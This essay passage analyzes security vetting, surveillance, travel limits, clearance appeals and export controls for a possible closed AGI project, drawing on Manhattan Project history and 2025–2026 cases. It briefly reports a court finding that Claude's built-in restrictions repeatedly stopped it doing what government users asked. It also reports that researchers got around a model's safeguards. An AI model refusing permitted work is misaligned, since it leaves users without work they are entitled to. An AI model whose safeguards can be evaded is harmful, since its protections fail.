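### What the investigators found

According to the Manhattan Project's official history, as reported by Secrecy News (2014), investigators handled more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the 100 espionage cases "confirmed". The history's word, "suspected", is more plausible, because 100 confirmed spies would have left far more evidence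 in prosecutions and Soviet records.

Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve* describes a secretary who lost her job over a letter left on a bus, and quotes the history's count of more than 1,200 corrected violations of the rules for handling classified material. Catching careless mistakes was useful because a lost document can end up anywhere, but it did much less against people who took care not to get caught. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* contrasts the history's flattering account of its agents' skill with the spies they missed.

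The investigators had more success when they started from a foreign intelligence service or its helpers. In March 1943, an FBI microphone in the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer in California, picked up a man giving him information about the Berkeley laboratory. Investigators identified the visitor as the physicist Joseph Weinberg, though he denied it and no court convicted him. They also closely watched the Soviet officer who had handled the chemist Clarence Hiskey, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Because most scientists are not spies, investigators usually learn more by watching a foreign officer, which can reveal every source who meets him.

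### What cleared Americans must report today

Current US rules rely mainly on self-reporting. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017, covers people with access to classified information and others in sensitive positions. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary and get approval. An agency can refuse if the trip would pose an unacceptable risk, and anyone who goes anyway may lose their clearance. Unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico need only a report within five business days of returning.

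Staff must also report any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, or the exchange of personal information. A cleared AI researcher must report a close friendship with a French colleague, but not a casual chat with one at a conference. People with the highest clearances must also report such things as foreign bank accounts, foreign property and a new roommate who is not an American. The directive also requires staff to report certain behavior by colleagues, including unexplained wealth and refusal to follow security rules.

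A duty to report foreign contacts makes it possible to remove someone for concealing a relationship without having to prove espionage, which is useful because a real spy will not report meeting his handler. It also gives loyal staff a routine way to report a suspicious approach, and it is far less intrusive than following people. The main difficulty for an AI project would be the number of reports, because researchers have friends, former classmates and coauthors in many countries. If a project counts each report against the person who made it, staff will stop reporting the doubtful cases, which are the ones it most needs to hear about.

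### Passport refusals and *Kent v. Dulles*

A person who objects to these rules can give up their clearance and travel freely, although they must still keep the secrets they know. During the early Cold War, the US government also blocked travel by people who knew no such secrets and had not agreed to any such rules.

In early 1952 the chemist Linus Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins, where his own work was a main subject. The State Department refused, saying the trip would not be in the best interests of the United States. Pauling had campaigned against nuclear weapons and loyalty oaths, and officials suspected him of being a communist, which he denied. After protests from scientists, the department gave him a limited passport that summer. It refused him again for later trips, until he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in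 1954 and needed to go to Stockholm.

The refusal kept Pauling, a leading scientist, from a meeting held largely to discuss his results, and the country gained no obvious security from keeping him at home. Some accounts say it also lost him the race to discover the structure of DNA, because he could not go to London and see Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs. That is doubtful, since he reached England later in 1952 and did not visit her laboratory.

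The Supreme Court limited the State Department's power to refuse passports on political grounds in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The department had refused passports to the painter Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl after they declined to swear whether they had been communists. The court ruled for them, five to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the Fifth Amendment protects the right to travel as part of a citizen's liberty, but he based the decision on the narrower ground that Congress had not given the Secretary of State power to refuse passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the court struck down a federal law that barred members of communist organizations from getting passports, because it applied regardless of what a member knew or intended. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), however, the court let the government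 revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad.

These cases leave a closed project considerable freedom to restrict travel. It could make travel approval a condition of access, and the government could probably revoke the passport of a former researcher who went abroad to give away the project's methods. A ban on foreign travel by everyone who knows how to train an advanced model would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict people based on their knowledge, regardless of their plans.

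### China's travel limits on AI researchers

China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies, and it now restricts some private AI researchers too. The first widely reported case at a private AI company came in March 2025, soon after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, which relays a report by The Information. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, but The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear how many were affected and whether the company or the state had given the order. Around the same time, Chinese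 authorities advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States.

By May 2026, Chinese government agencies required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that officials chose people individually by their importance to the country, whereas older rules were based mainly on rank or employer. Some AI engineers previously only had to report their trips. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that employers asked leading engineers to hand over their passports, sometimes citing company policy and sometimes government guidance.

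A new national regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on September 15. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for some other offenses to three years but sets no limit for this one. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The exception could easily cover most AI cases.

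The lawyers Song and Guan conclude that the regulation adds no general requirement to get permission to leave the country, so the approval rule for selected AI staff seems to rest on separate, unpublished instructions. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the analyst Chong Ja Ian says outsiders will learn how China uses the regulation only from actual cases.

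*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in late September the limits were extended to some executives' spouses and children, who now need approval even for short trips, and that officials plan to add more people over time. The measures do not bar all of these people from traveling, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family. Researchers can stay abroad more easily if their families are with them, so the approval rule probably serves to bring people back as much as to protect information.

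Nobody has published evidence that these limits have prevented a leak, or measured how many researchers they have driven away. Bloomberg's report predicts that they will make it harder to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may move abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. This is plausible because young engineers can see that promotion could bring travel restrictions. DeepSeek is also an odd choice for these limits if the aim is to protect secrets, because it published R1's weights and described its training. The limits can still help keep researchers and unpublished results in China, but they can't stop a researcher from sending those results abroad in a message.

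### What AI companies monitor

American AI companies concentrate their surveillance on their own systems. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements, describes three main kinds of software that investigators use. One gathers access logs from across the company in one place. Another looks for sensitive data leaving the network. A third learns each employee's usual behavior and flags unusual changes, such as when a researcher who normally opens 20 files a day suddenly opens 2,000. OpenAI's advertisement for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* also describes work on "anomalous activities".

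Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows why a company might want to combine software that looks for original files leaving the network, records of uploads, and software that compares employees with their own recent behavior. Ding had turned the files' contents into new PDFs, so the first kind of software could have missed them. A record of repeated uploads to a personal account gives investigators another way to notice. But he spread the copying over about a year, so software that compared him with his own recent past might have come to treat it as normal.

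These systems also produce false alarms. If software wrongly flags each employee on one working day in 1,000, a project with 2,000 staff gets two false alarms a day, or about 500 a year. This is tolerable because an investigator can usually check what the person opened and ask their manager why. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's internal-risk investigators may also conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff, and that their job includes finding out whether outsiders are targeting employees. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for these roles.

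Hiring for such work has grown quickly. The workforce data company Revelio Labs counted the following hires for counterintelligence functions, in figures that Reuters compiled and Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The numbers are only a rough guide to how closely the companies watch their staff, because they probably include people who track foreign hackers and both companies have grown. They also leave out software, which lets one investigator examine far more than an agent following Szilard could. Huxiu reports that Anthropic expects its investigators to work faster by using its AI model, Claude.

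### What watching private life adds

Monitoring work systems can reveal that a researcher stole a file, but not that they described a training method to someone over dinner. The best argument for surveillance of researchers' private lives is that nothing else could detect such a conversation.

Foreign intelligence services approach people through their private lives, including through romantic relationships. Monitoring software on an employer's network would be unlikely to detect such a relationship. Surveillance of a suspected agent's contacts with a foreign government could expose the agent, but that is a job for a government. An employer that read its engineers' private messages would learn a great deal about the engineers but little about any agent who had approached them.

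Former FBI counterintelligence officer Eric O'Neill told Fortune that an approach rarely starts with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and persistent questions about sensitive work. He recommends teaching executives to recognize manipulation themselves and giving others a way to step in when an executive won't listen.

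Other security professionals want much more vetting. According to Huxiu, the security company Verkada's chief security officer recommends that firms doing work important to national security check applicants' social connections, finances and social media, use polygraphs where necessary, and keep checking employees' finances. A private company could not lawfully do all of this. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, for example, and California restricts how employers screen people. Such checks would probably fall hardest on junior staff. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they like.

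An investigation can also extend into researchers' private lives. Huxiu, citing unnamed foreign media, says that OpenAI's security team opened the personal phones of three safety researchers the company later fired, and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. All three deny leaking. If the report is accurate, investigators learned whom the three had talked to but not what they said. An investigator who already suspects a leak may see such contact as confirmation, even when talking to outside safety researchers is part of the person's job.

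Researchers who expect surveillance will avoid some harmless contacts. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was lawful. Staff at a closed project would have more to lose than an anonymous reader, and might stop seeing a foreign friend, consulting a therapist or asking an outside expert whether a test result looks dangerous. The project would have no record of conversations that didn't take place, so it would tend to underestimate this harm.

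### What happens to the files

Surveillance records last longer than the reasons for collecting them. In June 1943 Army agents followed Oppenheimer to the San Francisco apartment of his former fiancée, Jean Tatlock, a onetime communist, and noted that he stayed overnight. Groves had him cleared the next month, and the record did not keep him from running Los Alamos. At his 1954 security hearing, during which the government was also eavesdropping on his lawyers, the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked him about that night, and the record helped to discredit him.

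Deleting all the records early would make it harder to identify spies later. The United States kept coded Soviet cables that it could not read at first, and used them to identify Fuchs and Hall years after the two began spying. If a rival's new model in 2030 turns out to use a closed project's methods from 2027, investigators will want to know who opened the relevant files that year.

That is a good reason to keep access logs for years, but a much weaker reason to keep notes on where employees slept or whom they dated. The project could limit inquiries into employees' private lives to cases where it has specific evidence about a person, require approval from someone outside the project, and destroy the private details if the inquiry ends without a finding. It should also keep the files away from managers, who may otherwise look through them when an employee becomes inconvenient.

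## What a person refused access can demand

If a project uses a security file to take away someone's access, that person will want to know why and have a chance to respond. American law calls such protections due process, after the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In a clearance case, the main protections are notice of the reasons, a chance to see the evidence, a hearing, a neutral judge and an appeal. Oppenheimer got notice and a hearing in 1954, but much of the evidence stayed hidden from his lawyers, and the man who chose his hearing board also voted on the outcome.

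These protections are partly for security, because a project that wrongly removes people loses their work. In the earlier example of a project with 2,000 staff and two spies, a strict polygraph test failed about 320 innocent people and, on average, 1.6 spies. Suppose everyone who failed lost access and then got a hearing, which restored half of the innocent people and, by mistake, one spy in ten. The project would get back 1,000 loyal people for each spy. Even a hearing that could not tell loyal people from spies would restore 200 loyal people for each spy. The hearing's success rates are invented, and a project with one very valuable secret might still refuse to risk readmitting a spy, but it would then lose the loyal people's work.

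### Three limits on secret dismissals

Kendrick Cole inspected food and drugs for the federal government in New York. His department dismissed him as a security risk over his alleged association with communists, under a 1950 law that allowed summary dismissals and that Eisenhower had extended to the whole civil service. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law covered only jobs directly concerned with the nation's safety. As a veteran, Cole could therefore appeal his dismissal to the Civil Service Commission. The ruling did not help people in sensitive jobs, and nearly every research job in a closed AGI project would be sensitive.

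William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was the general manager of ERCO, a private company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. A board cleared him in January 1952 after a hearing. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that decision without a hearing and told ERCO to keep Greene away from Navy work, so ERCO had to dismiss him. The charges concerned his former wife's communist friends and his visits to the Russian embassy, which he said were attempts to sell ERCO's products. At a second hearing, a year after he lost his job, the government called no witnesses. The board relied on confidential reports that Greene could not read, from informants its members had never met.

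The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person has "an opportunity to show that it is untrue". But the court held only that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized the military to take away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution required disclosure in clearance cases. After the ruling, a contractor's employee could contest a secret hearing, but only until Congress or the president explicitly authorized such hearings.

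Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which authorized the program and added most of the missing protections. A contractor's employee gets written reasons, as detailed as national security permits, then a hearing with a lawyer and a decision on each allegation. The employee can cross-examine most hostile witnesses on disputed points. The main exception is for confidential intelligence informants whose exposure, in the department head's judgment, would do substantial harm. The department head can also personally refuse access without any of these steps if they are incompatible with national security, and the employee cannot appeal that decision. Under the order, a refusal is not a finding about the employee's loyalty.

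Government employees rely on a different order, Executive Order 12968, issued by President Clinton in 1995. It gives them written reasons, the records behind the decision as far as secrecy allows, a chance to appear in person and an appeal to a panel, but no right to cross-examine anyone. On paper, a researcher employed by a contractor therefore gets a better hearing than one employed by the government. The Department of Energy, which would probably run a government AGI laboratory, gives both government and contractor employees a hearing before an administrative judge.

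### What the courts stopped reviewing in 1988

Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not review whether the refusal was justified. The board could still check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one and followed its procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to other work.

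The court had two main reasons. First, a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, which it thought outsiders were badly placed to check. Second, the board requires an agency to show that its case is more likely right than wrong, while the clearance rules count doubt against the employee. If the board applied its usual standard, it would restore people whom the clearance rules exclude. *Hill v. Department of Air Force*, a Tenth Circuit appeals decision from the same year (1988), quotes the sentence from *Egan* that agencies have relied on ever since: "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

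In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), decided four months after *Egan*, the court let a former CIA technician argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution. The agency had dismissed him after he told it he was gay. A statute let its director dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable, so the technician could not argue that the director had judged badly. The court allowed the constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly forbidden courts to hear them. The technician lost those claims in 1993.

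Lower courts have disagreed about which challenges to a clearance decision they can hear. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected a due process claim from a contractor's employee who had lost before a hearing examiner and an appeals board. The court reasoned that since nobody has a right to a clearance, nobody has a protected interest in a job that requires one. Appeals judges in Washington, D.C., have been willing to examine the methods an agency used, but not its judgment of the person.

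Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that officials cite the case to claim far more presidential power than it supports. The case began as a dispute over what Congress had meant in a statute on federal employment. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore write a fuller right of appeal into the law that created a closed project.

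### Clearances and the president's critics

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop in 2020. In March he told agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 named people. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, among them, and the order also covered the rest of former President Biden's family. An April order against Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had vouched for the 2020 election, also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, where he worked. In August the administration announced that it had revoked the clearances of 37 more officials, according to Particle's *Judge Blocks Trump Order Revoking Mark Zaid’s Security Clearance*. The revocations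 are still leading to lawsuits. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said in August 2026 that he would sue to get his clearance back, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

Mark Zaid, one of the 15 people named in the March 2025 memorandum, has represented government employees and whistleblowers for more than 30 years. His clients have included the official whose complaint about Ukraine the acting intelligence director held back in 2019. Zaid needs a clearance to read classified material in his clients' cases. He sued in May 2025, and on December 23 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop applying the memorandum to him. The judge called the revocation "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance*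 (2025).

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* summarizes Judge Ali's reasoning. Ali accepted that courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security, but found that the government had made no such prediction about Zaid, since it had given him no individual process. He thought Zaid would probably prove retaliation for protected speech, and also a denial of due process because the government had publicly called him disloyal and shut him out of his chosen profession. The ruling is preliminary and protects only Zaid, not the other 14 people.

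The government has appealed a judge's order to restore Mark Zaid's security clearance. In February 2026 it argued that only the executive branch can decide who has access to secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*. Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid*, reply for Zaid that the government does not dispute that it made no individual assessment of him. The appeals court in Washington heard the case in May, together with the government's appeals over four law firms whose staff had also lost their clearances. Four trial judges had struck down the orders against the firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. At the hearing, the firms' lawyer described a colleague who had received a clearance in February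 2025 after an exhaustive individual check and then lost it along with everyone else at the firm, The Texas Lawbook reports. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

Even if Zaid wins, his case may help few researchers in a closed project. He could challenge how the government revoked his clearance because it skipped the usual steps so openly. A more careful official could open a critic's file, find a real but minor lapse, send a notice, hold a hearing and revoke the clearance for that lapse. The critic would then have to argue that the official had weighed the lapse wrongly, a question *Egan* closed to review. The government seems to understand this. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that when the government agreed to obey Ali's order, it left open the possibility that agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons.

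Procedural rights can still be worth demanding. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired them for working on diversity and accessibility programs. The government has asked the full court to reconsider. An appeal inside the agency makes officials write down a reason, which a judge, a journalist or a member of Congress can later compare with how those officials treated other people, though the appeal may not save anyone's job.

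### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic raises a similar question about motive, although it concerns a company. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

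Two courts have disagreed about the government's motives. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting tougher AI regulation. He also found real grounds for concern about reliability, because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

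The statute normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets the department act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. The majority thought prompt notice afterward was fair enough. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

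A closed project could make the same distinction between refusing work and speaking against it. If a researcher criticizes a plan to automate AI research and also declines to work on it, her managers can say they removed her for declining. Sometimes that will be true, and a project does need people who will do the work.

A person also has fewer protections than a company. Congress gave companies like Anthropic a statutory right to notice, reply and review by an appeals court. The judges examined whether the department had adequate support for its decision, though they deferred to it heavily. A researcher who loses a clearance cannot get a court to examine whether the decision had adequate support, and usually has far less money for lawyers.

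### At-will employment and the California screening law

The Constitution's due process clauses bind governments, not private employers. Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason or holding a hearing. The law forbids dismissal for some reasons, such as race or retaliation for protected whistleblowing, and California also bars employers from controlling their employees' politics. A researcher who is locked out of a company's most sensitive project but keeps their job may have nothing to contest. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 could answer the company in public, but no general rule entitled them to a hearing.

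Job candidates in California have rights that many people refused a clearance lack. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how this hinders checks for foreign influence. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, because a foreign agent who read the report would learn which of his contacts the investigators had found and could warn the service that sent him.

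Just Security suggests two ways around the law. The government could do the sensitive part of the check under the June 2026 memorandum on AI security, keep its findings, and send the company only a recommendation. Or Congress could override the procedural requirements of California's act and similar state laws only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

The main objection is that secret reports contain mistakes that only their subject can correct. Suppose an investigator reports that a candidate named Wei Zhang wrote papers with a Chinese military university. Many people have that name, and the papers may be someone else's. The candidate could clear this up in five minutes if he saw the report. Otherwise he gets a rejection, and perhaps another from the next company that hires the same investigator. The override would also remove this protection in the jobs where a mistake harms a candidate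 most.

When the government only recommends refusing access, nobody may have to answer for the result. The company can say it relied on the government, and the government can say it only gave advice. In *Greene* the government similarly argued that the harm to Greene's career was an indirect by-product of protecting secrets, although ERCO had no real choice about excluding him. If Congress overrides the state law, it could keep only sources and methods secret and still require the employer to disclose plain facts, such as where the report says a person studied or worked. A spy would learn a little from those facts, but an innocent candidate could correct most errors.

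### When one employer holds the whole field

People often call a clearance a privilege, partly because someone refused one can usually practice the same profession elsewhere. The Supreme Court relied on that in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961). The Navy had barred Rachel Brawner, a short-order cook, from the Washington weapons factory where she worked, without giving her a hearing or a detailed reason. She lost, five to four. The majority pointed out that she could still cook anywhere else, and her employer had offered her a job at another restaurant. Greene, by contrast, could find no work in aeronautics without a clearance.

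A closed AGI project could put many researchers in Greene's position. If the government claimed most of the computing power needed to train advanced models, a person who specialized in training them would have no other American employer. An official who refused that person access would then be deciding whether they could practice their profession at all, so the cook's case would be a poor guide to what fairness required.

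A person refused access could look for other AI work, since hospitals, banks and universities would still need people who understand machine learning, and many of those jobs pay well. That is a good reply to someone who builds medical software and would like to join the project. It is a weaker reply to someone who has spent ten years training the largest models, unless the state protects only one company and its rivals keep training large models. Greene found other work too, but as an architectural draftsman, at $4,700 a year instead of $18,000.

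Losing access is also worse than never getting it. A candidate the project turns away knows none of its secrets and can talk freely to the next employer. A researcher it removes after five years may be unable to describe most of their recent work, use its methods elsewhere or take a job abroad. Greene waited three years for a full statement of the findings against him and six for his Supreme Court victory, by which time an AI researcher's knowledge and skills would be badly out of date. A deadline of a few weeks and full pay during the appeal would protect a removed researcher better than a right to sue.

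Owners of a closed project could rightly answer that its secrets would be worth more than an ordinary contractor's, so the case for caution grows along with the harm to the individual. The single-employer argument does not give anyone a right to stay. But while valuable secrets justify hiding an informant's name, they do not justify letting the manager whom a researcher criticized choose the judge, or leaving an appeal undecided for a year. As a legal claim, the single-employer argument would do better before a judge like Ali, who gave weight to Zaid's loss of his profession, than under *Dorfmont*, so it is more useful as advice to Congress.

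Britain partly addresses the problem of secret evidence by using special advocates, lawyers with clearances who can see material that the employee cannot and challenge it in a closed hearing. Its Supreme Court approved this in 2011 in the case of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin over a suspected terrorist plot. The court also held that the government did not have to give Tariq even the gist of the secret evidence. Once special advocates have read the secret file, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. An advocate for Wei Zhang might therefore miss the mistake about his name unless they had asked him beforehand which papers he wrote.

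## Recruitment: foreign-born researchers and those who would refuse the terms

A right of appeal helps only people who have applied to a closed AGI project or joined it. The project would also lose researchers in less visible ways. Its rules would exclude some, mostly because of their citizenship or ties abroad. Others would qualify but turn the job down, or leave after a year or two, because they disliked the terms.

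The owners can recover excluded researchers by rewriting a rule or granting waivers, but to win over those who refuse, they have to change the job itself, for instance by paying more or ending the restrictions sooner. If the rules exclude 30% of the researchers a project wants, and 20% of the rest refuse, it can hire 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of them. Exclusions can also cause refusals, since a researcher may refuse to join a project that has excluded her husband or her closest collaborator.

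If the work were classified, most of the people excluded would be excluded because they were not US citizens. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, allows only US citizens to hold a security clearance. An agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular program, but only to information that the government could release to that person's own country. For a Chinese citizen, that would rule out nearly all of the project's work.

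### How many leading researchers come from abroad

Most of the available figures describe researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares authors from 2019 and 2022, and The Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China* reports what share of researchers are of Chinese origin. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at US institutions in 2019 to see how many had stayed, and Ben's Bites' *CEIP study* gives the result.

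Other counts use different populations. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) covers people finishing PhDs, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied leading researchers already working in the United States.

| Finding | Population | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Leading AI researchers based in the US | July 2023 | CSET, cited by Just Security |
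| 38% took their first degree in China (27% in 2019) | Top NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2022 | The Asia Business Daily |
| 75% took their first degree in the US or China (58% in 2019) | Top NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2022 | MacroPolo |
| Nearly half are not US citizens | People earning AI-relevant PhDs in the US | Published January 2025 | White House |
| 87 of 100 still do research in the US | NeurIPS authors of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019 | 2025 | Ben's Bites |

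The second and third rows together imply that about 37% of the top authors at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in America. But these figures don't show how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Many researchers who studied or grew up abroad have since become citizens, and the AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of its employees were not citizens, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

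The Chinese share at US institutions may have changed since 2022, because fewer Chinese graduates now leave China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found most leading Chinese researchers worked for American companies and universities. By 2025, nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China worked there, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The United States therefore depends more on the researchers who came earlier, and they would be harder to replace.

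### How deemed exports work

Even unclassified work can be off limits to foreign staff. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company that wants to put a foreign engineer on a project has to work through several steps:

1. It checks whether the rules control the information. They exempt published research, so anyone may discuss a public paper. They may well cover an unpublished design for an advanced chip.
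2. It checks whether the engineer is a "foreign person". Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign, so a Chinese citizen with a green card needs no license. A Chinese citizen on a work visa may need one.
3. It checks whether sending the same information to the engineer's country would require a license. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.
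4. If the company needs a license, it applies for that one person and includes a résumé, which officials read for signs that he or she might pass the information on.
5. It keeps the engineer away from the controlled work until the license arrives. Even a conversation or a look at a colleague's screen can count as a release.

AI models make it harder to keep controlled information from foreign employees, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any company file. Weapons information falls under separate arms rules, and the US government's policy under those rules is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A Just Security article therefore predicts that laboratories will keep some employees out of tests that try to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain chemical and biological tests. Many safety researchers run such tests.

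### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to cut off all of Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's AI models. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, according to Cyber Security News (2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

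Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that foreign users could get help with hacking. The government was not accusing any employee. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. NDTV reports that managers gave staff several different explanations, and that one worker asked colleagues whether anyone knew what to believe.

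Letters of this kind, which tell one company that it needs a license, are fairly routine for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also describes the letter's legal theory as new. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

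On June 26 a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as listed organizations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

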